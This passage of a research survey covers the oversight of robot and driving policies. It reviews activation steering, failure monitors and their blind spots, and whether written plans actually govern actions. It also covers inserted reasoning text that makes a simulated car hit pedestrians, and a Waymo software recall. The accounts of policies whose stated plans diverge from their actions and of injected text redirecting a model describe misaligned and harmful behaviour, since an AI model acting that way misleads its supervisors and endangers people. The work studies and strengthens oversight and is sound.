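These results seem to conflict with other edits that send a robot to a different object. As the previous section described, a BSF edit at the object's name redirected MolmoAct2 in all 60 closed-loop trials, and the edits of Buurmeijer and colleagues made π0.5 choose the banana every time. If policies only replay paths to fixed coordinates, it is surprising that changing a few features works in scenes that were not used to find those features. The studies differ in the edit location, the model and its training data.

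Most of the difference comes from where the edit is made. The BSF edit at the object's name is in layer 3, and Buurmeijer and colleagues also edit the backbone, before the action expert has computed a movement. The rest of the network still receives the camera images and can use them to find the newly chosen object. Grant and colleagues overwrite the end of the expert, when the movement has already been computed. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* finds a similar progression inside MolmoAct2, from the object's name in an early layer to the target's position in a late one.

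Grant and colleagues provide the best test of this explanation, because they also edited the backbone. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, then tried to restore the task by changing the activations at the filler positions.

| Successes at the chosen task | π0.5 | GR00T N1.5 | X-VLA | SmolVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filler only | 12 of 150 | 3 of 100 | 2 of 90 | 0 of 50 | 6 of 30 |
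| Filler with edit | 113 of 150 | 93 of 100 | 50 of 90 | 26 of 50 | 8 of 30 |
| Filler with random edit | 6 of 150 | 10 of 100 | 3 of 90 | 0 of 150 | 6 of 30 |
| True instruction | 139 of 150 | 91 of 100 | 86 of 90 | 46 of 50 | 30 of 30 |

In π0.5, adding one direction at layer 2 was enough to select a task, which the policy then carried out itself. Overwriting the same model's expert instead replays a path. The layer 2 edit supplied a goal where none was given, so the result doesn't show whether the edit could override a competing instruction, as the BSF edit did.

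The results also depend on the model. The early edit failed in OpenVLA-OFT, which processes images, instructions and actions in a single stack, and SmolVLA needed a different vector at each text position. But differences between models can't fully explain the conflicting results, because both kinds occur in π0.5.

Training data probably determines how well a policy finds objects in new places after an edit makes them the target. LIBERO repeats a small number of layouts, while DROID covers many real scenes. Grant and colleagues tried to test the role of data by fine-tuning π0.5 on 168, 512 and 1,693 LIBERO episodes. The robot performed the injected task in all 54 trials after each fine-tuning run. This result is weak evidence about the role of data, because overwriting the last layers would play back the injected task's movements however well the policy had learned to find objects. The smaller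 sets also came from the same ten tasks, so the amount of data varied much more than its diversity.

A direct test would combine the two experiments of Grant and colleagues on their real arm. They could move the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its usual place and edit the backbone to select a task. If the arm went to the object, the edit would have selected a goal that the policy can pursue in a changed scene. If the arm went to the old coordinates, the memorised path would begin much earlier in the network than the playback experiments can show.

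## Monitors that try to catch robot failures from internal signals

A timely warning can help a person supervising a robot prevent an accident, even if they don't know how the policy chose each movement. Several research groups have tried to get such warnings from a policy's activations, using monitors that read them while the policy runs and leave it unchanged. These monitors can use any signal that accompanies failure, even one that the policy doesn't use to choose its actions.

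### From activations to an alarm

At each time step, a small model computes a score from the policy's activations. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold, which its designers set using successful runs. The alarm has to come early enough for a person or a backup controller to step in.

Most of this work starts from *SAFE* (2025). Its detector reads the vector eₜ that the last layer of a VLA produces at step t. In the simpler of two versions, a small network g maps each vector to a number, a function σ squeezes that number between 0 and 1, and the score is the running total:

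sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ)).

Training raises the score in failed runs and lowers it in successful ones. The other version uses an LSTM, a recurrent network that keeps information about earlier steps. For both versions, people only have to label whether a run failed, not when.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting limits with a chosen error rate. The method uses scores from further successful runs, called calibration runs, to calculate an average μₜ and a margin hₜ for each step. A new successful run should then stay below μₜ + hₜ at every step with probability 1 − α, so α = 0.05 allows false alarms in at most 5% of successful runs. This guarantee requires new runs to come from the same distribution as the calibration runs, so it no longer holds when the robot gets an unfamiliar task, where a warning would be most useful.

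Most studies measure detectors by AUROC (called AUC in earlier sections), which here is the chance that a random failure gets a higher score than a random success. Over four combinations of policy and simulator, SAFE averaged 0.78 on tasks it had not been trained on. The best alternative, which compared activations with those from known successes and failures, averaged 0.74. The probabilities that OpenVLA assigned to its own action tokens, a common measure of uncertainty in language models, scored only 0.50 to 0.54. SAFE also did best on a real robot arm, over 13 tasks with 60 runs each, and it added less than a millisecond per step.

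A running total also grows with the length of a run. In simulators, failed runs usually continue until the time limit, while successful ones end early. A detector that only counted steps could therefore separate the two perfectly by the end of a run, without giving any useful warning.

### Finding when a run goes wrong

SAFE labels only whole runs, so if a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then misses the bowl, training treats the good grasp as part of the failure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same labels but trains the detector to identify which steps matter.

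The detectors' training has two parts. The first penalises a detector unless its highest score in a failed run exceeds its highest score in a successful run by a set margin. The peak in the failed run can occur at any step. The second part treats the sharpest rise in a failed run's score as the start of the failure, and requires the average score after that point to be higher than the average before it.

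The table shows balanced accuracy on tasks held out from training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. VLABench is a simulated benchmark of language-guided tabletop tasks.

| Policy and tasks | SAFE, running total | Hide-and-Seek |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.775 | 0.834 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.801 | 0.892 |
| π0.5, VLABench | 0.641 | 0.713 |
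| π0.5, real arm, cubes | 0.797 | 0.914 |
| π0.5, real arm, kitchen objects | 0.878 | 0.972 |

Most of the gain comes from the first part of the training. That part alone reached 0.825 with OpenVLA, averaged over familiar and unfamiliar tasks, and adding the second part raised this to 0.843. The second part alone reached only 0.579, because the sharpest rise is not very informative until the scores separate failures from successes.

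These accuracies are averages over thresholds with α set to 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25. At these settings, a monitor may stop up to a quarter of successful runs, and few users would accept that from a robot that usually succeeds.

### Reading how much of the task is left

Monitors can also be trained without examples of failure. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on π0.5's activations to predict the fraction of a run that remained, 1 − t/T, where t is the time elapsed and T is the run's total length. This label can be computed automatically from successful demonstrations. The probe reached an R² of 0.95 on VLABench. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction did not make the policy act as if it were further along in the task, but the researchers tried only one direction, layer and strength.

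In *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026), the monitor's score is the probe's estimate of the fraction of the task remaining, minus the fraction that should remain given the time elapsed. If successful runs take 20 seconds on average, a quarter of the task should remain after 15 seconds. If the probe's estimate at that point is 0.60, the score is 0.35, and the robot is probably stuck.

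The researchers tested this on 600 simulated runs, half of which failed, across six tasks. The AUROC was 0.909 for telling failed runs from successful ones and 0.788 for telling whether the robot was failing at a given moment. SAFE reached 0.930 and 0.894, but it also had 300 failed runs to learn from. The next table shows how many failures each monitor had caught by different points in the run, with thresholds that stopped 5% of successful runs.

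| Monitor | 25% of episode | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE, running total | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE, LSTM | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |

A monitor can have an AUROC above 0.9 and still miss a third of all failures, and it may catch few of them in the first half of the episode. Some of this delay is unavoidable, because a robot that drops an object late in the episode wasn't failing earlier.

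The researchers report that, on a real arm, the progress probe recognised failure moment by moment with an average AUROC of 0.78 over six tasks, but the six task scores they list average 0.72. For FAIL-Detect, a monitor that looks for unusual activations, they report 0.69, but its task scores average 0.76, so the probe's lead may not be real. The probe's lowest score was 0.26, for pouring coffee beans, where it tended to rate failures above successes. When the researchers left that task out of training, the score rose to 0.84. Each task had only ten failed and ten successful runs, and a swing this large suggests that the individual task scores are unreliable.

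### Watching attention to the named object

A robot that is about to move the wrong object may attend to that object first. *OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) builds a monitor on this idea. Each time the policy is queried, the monitor measures how much attention each image patch receives, weighted by its influence on the predicted action. It then uses object outlines from the simulator to divide this weighted attention into four shares: the objects named in the instruction, the strongest competing object, all other objects and the gripper.

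The monitor compares these shares with those from one successful run of the same task. Successful runs can differ in speed, so it uses dynamic time warping, which stretches one series to fit the other without changing the order of events. If c(i, j) is the difference between step i of the new run and step j of the reference, the lowest cost of aligning the two up to those steps is

D(i, j) = c(i, j) + min[D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)].

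One measure tracks how well the run so far matches some opening part of the reference. A robot that stalls would pass this check because the alignment allows waiting, so a second measure tracks whether the run has matched the whole reference yet. The monitor stops the robot when either measure stays abnormal for three seconds.

Darwish and colleagues tested four VLAs on ten LIBERO tasks, with 130 reworded instructions for each policy and a limit of 20 seconds per run.

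| Policy | Failures caught | Successes stopped | Median time of stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA | 58 of 67 | 3 of 63 | 10.3 s |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 | 5 of 115 | 9.6 s |
| UniVLA | 24 of 25 | 3 of 105 | 11.5 s |
| π0.5 | 11 of 11 | 5 of 119 | 5.0 s |

The monitor caught 87% to 100% of failures and stopped 3% to 5% of successes. These false-stop rates are close to the researchers' 5% target, but they set the thresholds on the same successful runs, leaving out one at a time. When they more strictly separated the runs used for the averages from those used for the threshold, the share of failures caught fell to 76% for OpenVLA-OFT and 84% for UniVLA. They calculated the stops afterwards from recorded runs, so the tests don't show what would happen to a robot halted mid-movement.

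Most of the missed failures involved correct attention. The policy attended to the right object, but the gripper physically missed it.

Yang and Mokalla, in *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, also found that attention helped predict π0.5's failures, though the confidence of probes for the direction of movement was a stronger predictor. Each measure summarises a whole episode, so the results don't show how early a monitor could warn of a failure.

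### False alarms when failures are rare

More than half of OpenVLA's runs in the OGAM test failed, so 58 of the 61 alarms were real. A robot in regular use should fail much less often. If a share f of episodes fail, and the monitor catches a share c of failures and stops a share a of successes, the share of alarms that are real is

fc / [fc + (1 − f)a].

If a policy fails in 2% of episodes, 20 of every 1,000 episodes fail and 980 succeed. A monitor with OGAM's rates for OpenVLA would catch 58/67 of the failures, or about 17, miss the other three, and stop 3/63 of the successes, or about 47. Only 27% of its alarms would be correct. Half would be correct if the policy failed in about 5% of episodes, or if the monitor stopped only 1.8% of successes.

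The estimate of 47 false alarms is uncertain, because three false stops in 63 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 13%, or 10 to 130 false alarms. The catch rate might not carry over to a policy that rarely fails, because the failures in the test were caused by rewording the instruction. Such a policy probably follows its instructions well, so more of its failures would be the physical misses that OGAM tends to overlook.

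### Alarms with named features

An alarm is more useful if it comes with a reason. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026), the monitor uses SAE features with names such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". A feature kept its name only if, in new episodes, the named condition held at least 90% of the time the feature was on. For each feature, the monitor records whether it is on, how much of the time it has recently been on and how often it switches. For most of the policies, a linear model turns these records into a score.

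The study compared this with a monitor that reads the full activations. One of the policies, LingBot-VLA, is a different model from the LingBot-VA in earlier sections.

| Policy and tasks | AUROC, named features | AUROC, full activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA, three LIBERO groups | 0.89 to 1.00 | 0.91 to 1.00 |
| π0.5, four LIBERO tasks | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.58 | 0.60 |
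| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| π0.5, real arm, pot and lid | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| π0.5, real arm, stacking cups | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Named features predicted failure about as accurately as full activations. The score of 0.58 is due more to the test than to the features. Ahmed and colleagues scored only the opening frames because failed LingBot-VLA runs continue to the time limit, and run length would have revealed which runs had failed. But in 58 of the 91 failures to lift the pot, the problem arose only after both arms had grasped it.

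For π0.5 in simulation, a rule that flagged any run longer than 95% of successful runs raised its alarm a median of 158 steps after the failure began. The feature monitor took 10 steps, so it was not simply responding to how long a run had lasted.

On the real arm, the pot-and-lid task had 11 failures and 8 successes. The best monitor reached an AUROC of 0.84, with a 95% interval from 0.64 to 1.00. This figure is somewhat optimistic because the researchers specified several monitors in advance and picked the best after seeing the scores. The main monitor scored 0.70, with an interval that includes 0.5, the score expected from guessing. The recordings also contain little to detect, because the operator stopped each failing attempt after about two seconds.

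The explanations were less successful than the alarms. A language model wrote a short diagnosis from the feature record, but it identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures and 3 of the 8 pot-and-lid failures that could be checked. A simple rule applied to the same record did about as well, so the features probably lacked the information needed to identify the type of failure.

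A feature's name can also be misleading about what the feature causes. π0.5 has a feature that is active when the arm is about to move in a certain direction, but holding it at a high value reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. The feature predicts the movement well enough for an alarm, but it would be wrong to diagnose it as the movement's cause.

### Internal monitors compared with outside ones

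Monitors can also use external signals, such as the robot's actions or video of the task. Sentinel, a system described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), uses both. It compares successive action chunks where they overlap in time. Large disagreements suggest erratic behaviour, as when a robot keeps switching between two ways round an obstacle. This check can't detect a robot that puts an object in the wrong place with consistent actions, so a vision-language model also checks the video for lack of progress. Together, the two checks caught over 97% of failures in tests with diffusion policies.

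Bhardwaj and colleagues compared internal and outside monitors on their six simulated tasks. The AUROC is for whole episodes.

| What the monitor reads | Trained on failures | All tasks | Unseen tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activations, progress probe | no | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Activations, SAFE (running total) | yes | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Activations, unusual values | no | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Camera images, unusual values | no | 0.87 to 0.88 | 0.66 to 0.67 |
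| Actions, uncertainty | no | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Actions, agreement between chunks | no | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Video, fine-tuned Robometer | yes | 0.92 | not tested |

Monitors that flagged anything unusual worked poorly on new tasks, whether they read images or activations, because a new task looks unusual even when the robot does it well. The main advantage of reading activations here is speed. Robometer, a video model with four billion parameters that estimates progress, matched the accuracy of the internal monitors after fine-tuning, but it took 550 milliseconds per check, compared with 0.03 milliseconds for the progress probe.

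Other comparisons are less favourable to video. With OpenVLA on LIBERO, Park and colleagues found a balanced accuracy of 0.843 for their detector and 0.712 for a general vision-language model, which took 2.3 seconds per step. But they counted a run as failed if the vision-language model judged even one frame to be a failure. If a model had a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each frame, independently, it would reject 63% of successful 100-frame runs. The vision-language model also had no training on the robot's failures, unlike their detector.

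Monitoring a robot's actions can work nearly as well as monitoring the policy's attention. When Darwish and colleagues applied OGAM's stopping rule to actions, it caught 72% of OpenVLA's failures, compared with 87% when applied to attention. For the other three policies, the number of failures caught differed by at most one. Agreement between action chunks, which was no better than guessing in the table above, caught 82% to 93% of failures in the three policies where the team could test it. The ranking of monitors evidently depends heavily on the policy and the tasks.

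Internal and outside monitors may also miss different failures. If a policy mistakes one object for another, its activations may look like those of a normal run, but a separate video model could detect the mistake. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect a similar problem with the coffee beans, because spilled beans take up a small part of the image and may barely change the policy's activations.

### Familiar conditions and the wrong task done well

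Most of these tests use conditions close to those the monitor was built for. Held-out tasks usually share the policy, robot and simulator with the training tasks, and OGAM's tests also kept every object in its usual place. The *SAFE* paper leaves open whether a detector would transfer to another robot or from simulation to reality. In one exception, Bhardwaj and colleagues disturbed the camera image with noise, blur, colour shifts or obstructions. The progress probe had not been trained on such images, but it distinguished disturbed runs from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.96. SAFE reached 0.86 to 0.89 on types of disturbance absent from its training data.

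A monitor trained on successful movements may fail to detect when a robot competently carries out the wrong task. Bhardwaj and colleagues showed this with π0.5 by changing the fruit named in an instruction, for example from a pear to a peach. In all 10 trials, the policy still reached for the original fruit. Making the same change to the instruction on recorded runs hardly altered the progress probe's estimates, so a robot that put the pear on the plate when asked for the peach would appear to be making normal progress.

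The choice of layer may explain this. The probe used activations from layer 0, averaged over all positions. In the paper's notation, layer 0 is the input to the backbone, before attention has combined the words with the image. If the probe did use that input, changing one word would only shift its estimate by a small constant, and it could not detect whether the object being moved is the one named. Another probe, trained at layer 10 with mismatched instructions labelled as no progress, did react to the changed word, but its R² on normal runs fell from 0.95 to 0.33.

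OGAM is better suited to noticing a wrong object because it tracks attention to the objects in the instruction. Darwish and colleagues also gave the policies 87 new combinations of actions and objects from a familiar scene. None of the four policies carried out any of them, including the 24 that were feasible. In 43 cases, OpenVLA performed or attempted a task from its training. The monitor rejected all of OpenVLA's runs, but since none succeeded, the test doesn't show whether the monitor would let a robot finish an unfamiliar task it was doing correctly.

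A robot can also attend to the right object and still do the wrong thing with it. If it smoothly carries out a harmful request, every signal described here could look normal. Darwish and colleagues use a separate language model to screen instructions before the robot starts. If a policy writes out a plan, an overseer could check that as well, provided the plan determines what the robot does.

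## Tests of whether a robot's stated reasoning governs its actions

Some policies write a plan in words before they move. Roboticists call this embodied chain-of-thought, after the reasoning that language models write before answering. A supervisor can read the plan before the robot acts, whereas an alarm based on activations often comes only after the robot has started to fail. The designers also say that a person can correct the plan. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Zawalski and colleagues used human feedback to rewrite a policy's plans and raised its success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. Reading and correcting plans helps only if the robot's movements depend on the text.

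### How a policy learns to plan in words

Robot demonstrations usually come with a single instruction and no reasoning, so researchers have to add the reasoning themselves. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, had Google's Gemini model watch demonstration videos and divide each one into subtasks. The resulting text lists the whole plan, the steps already done and the next step. They then fine-tuned π0 to minimise

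L = ½L_text + ½L_action,

where L_text is the next-token loss on the plan and L_action is the flow-matching loss on the motor commands. The model generates one special marker when it switches to writing and another when it switches to moving, so one plan can cover many movements.

The plan enters the computation as extra context. If o stands for the images and the instruction, z for the plan and a for the action, then

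p(z, a | o) = p(z | o) · p(a | z, o).

The second factor also contains o, so the policy can compute the movement directly from the images and the instruction and ignore the plan. Training on demonstrations does little to prevent this, because the plan, the instruction and the movement always agree in the demonstrations. π0.5's response to altered instructions showed that a policy can encode text it hardly uses.

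*DeepThinkVLA* (2025) introduced a policy of the same name and found evidence that a robot's stated reasoning may not govern its actions. When the researchers changed the effects of the robot's actions, the success rate fell by 32.0 percentage points for a version trained only to imitate annotated reasoning and by 31.6 points for a version without reasoning. They therefore added reinforcement learning that rewards the whole sequence of reasoning and actions when the robot completes the task.

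### Useful reasoning and faithful reasoning

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that produces the action. Suppose a car changes lanes and gives a fallen tree as the reason. If the reasoning is faithful, the car should stay in its lane in the same scene without the tree.

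They first compared two versions of Alpamayo, Nvidia's driving model, which writes a short explanation before it plans a path. One version had learned only from annotated demonstrations, and the other had also been trained with reinforcement learning. An annotator judged both versions' explanations for 200 driving samples. The second version's sideways error improved most reliably where its explanation was also better. But better driving didn't require a better explanation, since the error also often improved where both explanations misdescribed the scene or only the first version's fitted it.

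Faithfulness can be tested directly by overwriting part of the reasoning and checking whether the action changes to match. Foutter and colleagues consider this impractical as a training objective, so they reward consistency instead. A critic model called Pinocchio checks five kinds of consistency, such as whether the description fits the scene and whether the path fits the stated decision. The table shows results on about 20,000 German driving scenes held out from training.

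| Training | Average path error | All five links consistent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations only | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Plus reward for path accuracy | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Plus reward for matching expert reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| Plus rewards for path accuracy and consistency | 4.32 | 61.4% |

Gemini labelled the critic's training data and also scored the final results, so some of the gain may reflect Gemini's biases. It agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, because a policy can produce a coherent explanation while computing its path some other way.

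They then added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their model's reasoning and path both responded to the hazard, and agreed with each other, in 7.6% of scenes (about five), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5. The 1.6-fold improvement they report is therefore a difference of about two scenes.

### Swapping the object in the plan

Trinh and colleagues overwrote the reasoning of DeepThinkVLA, which writes a new plan before every chunk of ten actions. They automatically replaced each object's name with another from a fixed list, so "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They edited the instruction, the plan or both, and ran 600 episodes per condition on the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks.

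| Instruction | Plan | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | the policy's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | objects swapped | 76.5% |
| Objects swapped | written by the policy from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects swapped | correct plan inserted | 59.3% |

The correct plan recovered 47.8 percentage points of lost success with the wrong instruction still in place, and success improved on all ten tasks. The plan's content evidently affects what this policy does. But success remained 38.0 points below normal, a larger gap than the 5 to 15 points the researchers had predicted before the test.

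The size of the recovery is hard to interpret because the edit both removes a wrong plan and supplies a right one. Testing the robot with no plan would show how much of the gain comes from removing the wrong one. The altered instruction can also contain a remaining clue, since the stove may be the only thing in the scene the robot can turn on.

Swapping objects only in the plan lowered performance by 20.8 points on LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't reveal the task. In earlier runs on the other three groups of LIBERO tasks, the same edit lowered performance by only 3 to 6 points. Policies may differ in which text they follow. Trinh and colleagues cite a test in which another policy, GraspVLA, received plans that didn't match its instructions. It carried out the plan's task in 94% of trials and the instruction's task in none.

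### Plans that the robot doesn't need

A later study of DeepThinkVLA, *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite. It kept the instruction correct and replaced the plan in 100 episodes of LIBERO-Plus, a version of the LIBERO benchmark with changed textures, lighting and surrounding objects.

| Plan given to the policy | Success |
| --- | --- |
| Its own | 86% |
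| Corrected | 89% |
| Object names changed | 87% |
| Intended action reversed | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The edits changed the gripper's commands in 19% to 27% of affected chunks, but gibberish changed them about as often as meaningful edits did.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the conflict with Trinh and colleagues' results. Their object swap lowered performance by about 8 points on average across the four LIBERO groups, and their large recovery occurred only when the instruction was wrong. The test by Karnik and colleagues would probably have missed most of an 8-point loss, although its margin of error for changed object names allows a drop of at most about 5 points. DeepThinkVLA seems to use the plan mainly as a second source for the goal, so the plan matters little when the instruction and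 the scene already make the goal clear.

The policy follows its plan's statements about the next movement much less closely. Karnik and colleagues found an intention to grasp or release in 81% of plans. The gripper then moved in the stated direction in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and stayed within 2 millimetres of its position in the rest. A plan can mention a grasp well before the arm reaches the object, so the lack of movement isn't surprising, but the opposite movements are harder to explain. When the plan stated an intention to release, the gripper closed in 23.7% of chunks and opened in 8.7%.

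Karnik and colleagues had set out to repair mistaken plans as the policy wrote them. Their system, TRUST, is a separate model that sees the camera images and the unfinished plan and estimates whether the finished plan will be correct. When the estimate is low, TRUST changes the probability p(w) of each of the ten likeliest next tokens to

p′(w) ∝ p(w) · exp(βg(w)),

where g(w) is the predicted log-odds of a correct plan if the policy chooses token w. With β = 10, the setting for DeepThinkVLA, an advantage of 0.1 in log-odds makes a token 2.7 times as likely relative to another.

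With TRUST, a supervisor would have seen far more accurate plans, but the robot performed no better. Another AI model judged 90.2% of the statements about whether the robot was holding something to be correct, up from 69.3% without TRUST. Task success over 1,509 episodes went from 78.9% to 78.3%.

### Text that can make a car brake

TRUST had more effect on Alpamayo 1.5. In simulated driving, correct reasoning rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. The number of clips with a collision fell from 46 to 32 among 300 difficult clips (15.3% to 10.7%), but only from 144 to 136 among all 888. It therefore rose from 98 to 104 among the other 588, so the overall safety benefit is uncertain.

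*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) inserted reasoning text directly into Alpamayo 1.5. On an empty simulated road, text about a nonexistent car left the vehicle 20 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. In other tests, there were obstacles on the simulated road, but the inserted text said that the road was clear and the model should accelerate. The vehicle hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four, but still stopped for a car blocking the lane. Without the inserted text, it stopped every time. The effects may be smaller on real roads, because Alpamayo learned from real video and the simulator's images were unfamiliar.

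A second driving model, ORION, shows that agreement between text and movement doesn't prove that the text governs the movement. ORION's stated intentions matched its actions more consistently than Alpamayo's did. When one of its explanations that had preceded braking was inserted elsewhere, it shortened the predicted path by 0.44 metres on average. Shuffling the words shortened the path by almost as much (0.43 metres), and repeating the word "depicts" nearly doubled the effect. The text and the action probably agree because both depend on the same images.

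In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) compared each edit to a model's stated reasoning with a paraphrase, to control for wording. In Alpamayo 1.5, changing the meaning moved the path 14% to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. They call this effect weak, but rewriting the stated decision moved the end of the path 2.1 metres further than a paraphrase did, which could take a car out of its lane if the shift was sideways.

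They also found that Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the side stated in its reasoning, left or right, in only 71 of 155 scenes. This measure may understate the agreement, because some of the statements concern a slight nudge around an obstacle, while a bend in the road can determine which side the path ends on. Another model, AutoVLA, matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes, yet deleting its reasoning affected its path more than changing the reasoning's meaning did.

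Effects also vary between scenes. In the one scene that *CausalDriveBench* (2026) probed, contradictory explanations did not change Alpamayo 1.5's path. Together with the pedestrian trials and LIBERO-Goal results, this suggests that text has the most influence when the images leave the right action unclear. Corrections could help most in those situations, but hallucinated or malicious text could also do the most harm.

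### Checking movements against the plan

Wu, Li and colleagues found that even with their smallest training set, the policy always wrote correct plans on familiar tasks. Most failures came from movements that didn't carry out those plans. For example, the robot might plan to pick up the soup but then grasp the cream cheese.

The proposed remedy, SEAL, generates ten candidate action sequences for each step of the plan and simulates where each one leads. A vision-language model compares the predicted final image with the planned step, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes. SEAL succeeded in 94% to 97% of familiar tasks. On new combinations of learned skills, increasing the number of candidates from one to ten raised the success rate by 15 percentage points. With a changed background and camera angle, its success rate was 45%, more than 17 points above the next best method.

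SEAL makes the robot's actions match its plan without requiring the policy to depend on that plan. If the plan is wrong, the robot will carry it out more reliably. The checker receives only images from the start of the episode and the end of each sequence, so it could approve a movement that hits something on the way. These tests used a high-fidelity simulator to predict outcomes, but a real robot would need a learned model or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings.

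### Cutting the reasoning short

Another test asks how much the action changes if the policy has to act before it has finished reasoning. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, studied a policy that works through a fixed series of steps, including the plan, the current subtask, the next movement and the visible objects. If A is the action after all the reasoning and Aᵢ the action after only the first i steps, their score is

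AFᵢ = ‖Aᵢ − A‖₁,

the sum of the absolute differences between the two actions. A high score means that the later steps matter.

The score was notably low when the policy wrote no reasoning at all, so it often chose nearly the same action without a plan as it did with one. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the policy's origin in OpenVLA, which had learned to act without reasoning. The scores for half-finished reasoning could therefore be higher because the missing steps contained something the policy needed, or because the interrupted text was unlike anything in its training.

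Fast ECoT was designed mainly for speed. Reusing earlier reasoning and updating it in the background cut the time per step from the original policy's 5.0 seconds to 0.69 seconds, while average success on LIBERO rose from 70% to 78%. However, this version acts without waiting for the update, so a supervisor may be reading an outdated plan. It also scored lower on the truncation measure.

### Reasoning without words

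Some designers avoid the delay by replacing words with vectors. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) starts training with written reasoning and gradually moves it into continuous activations, so the finished policy produces no written reasoning. In *Think Less, Act Early* (2026), a policy with latent reasoning succeeded in 98.3% of trials at 144 milliseconds per decision. A policy whose written reasoning was cut short to fit the same time succeeded in 78.8%, which was lower than the 91.2% for a policy with no reasoning.

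Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, argue that words are also too coarse for control, since one written step can cover many chunks of movement. Their policy produces up to two "thoughts", compresses each into 128 numbers and uses them as context for its actions. During training, a slowly updated copy of the policy must also predict the right actions from the same numbers, which makes them usable by more than one network. On LIBERO-PRO, the policy's average success rate was 64%, compared with 58% for π0.5. When objects had moved, it was 39%, compared with 27% for π0.5.

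People can view these thoughts only as a plot that reduces them to a few dimensions. In one trial on a real robot, someone threw the target socks from left to right while the robot was working, and the plotted curve moved from the pattern for socks on the left towards the pattern for socks on the right. This suggests that the thoughts follow the target. But a supervisor would need earlier runs with known targets to recognise the pattern, and could not correct a mistake by editing a sentence.

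Some evidence suggests that people can recover what such vectors contain. *Think Less, Act Early* trained probes on its policy's latent states and found information about geometry, the state of execution and progress through the task. Some of this information was available without latent reasoning, since a version that lacked it still allowed a position estimate with an error of 2.71 centimetres. In language models, *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) improved reasoning performance by shifting the vectors along directions that probes had found, which indicates that those directions affect the answer.

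Other researchers train a model to translate the vectors into text. *Fast-ThinkAct* (2026) adds a language model to do this and acknowledges that its descriptions are sometimes plausible but inaccurate. The robot does not use the translation to choose its actions, so correcting it would not change what the robot does. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) trains a single vision-language model both to answer questions from its latent vectors and to translate them into written reasoning steps. This makes the vectors more likely to contain what the text describes, but the answer may still depend on other information in them.

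Researchers could also test latent thoughts with edits like those Trinh and colleagues made to written plans. They could swap the latent thoughts of two runs with different targets, then compare the new translation with the robot's new movement. In the policy of Wu, Matsushima and Ota, the swap would replace at most 256 numbers. If the translation changed to the other target but the arm still went to the original one, the translation would mislead a supervisor who read it.

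## Evidence from deployed systems: does overseeing embodied agents face obstacles of its own?

Most of the studies above took place in simulators or laboratories. The fullest public records on learned systems in daily use concern cars, because the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can demand documents from manufacturers and publishes some of the correspondence. These records show what investigators want to know after something goes wrong, and whether a network's activations might have helped them.

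### Robotaxis and school buses

In August 2025 Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Some cars running it stopped for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to the new method. The software wrongly classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so a function meant to keep such vehicles moving sent the car forward. The first known case was on 22 September. Engineers identified the fault in October, and a fix reached all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In December Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles, reporting that it knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

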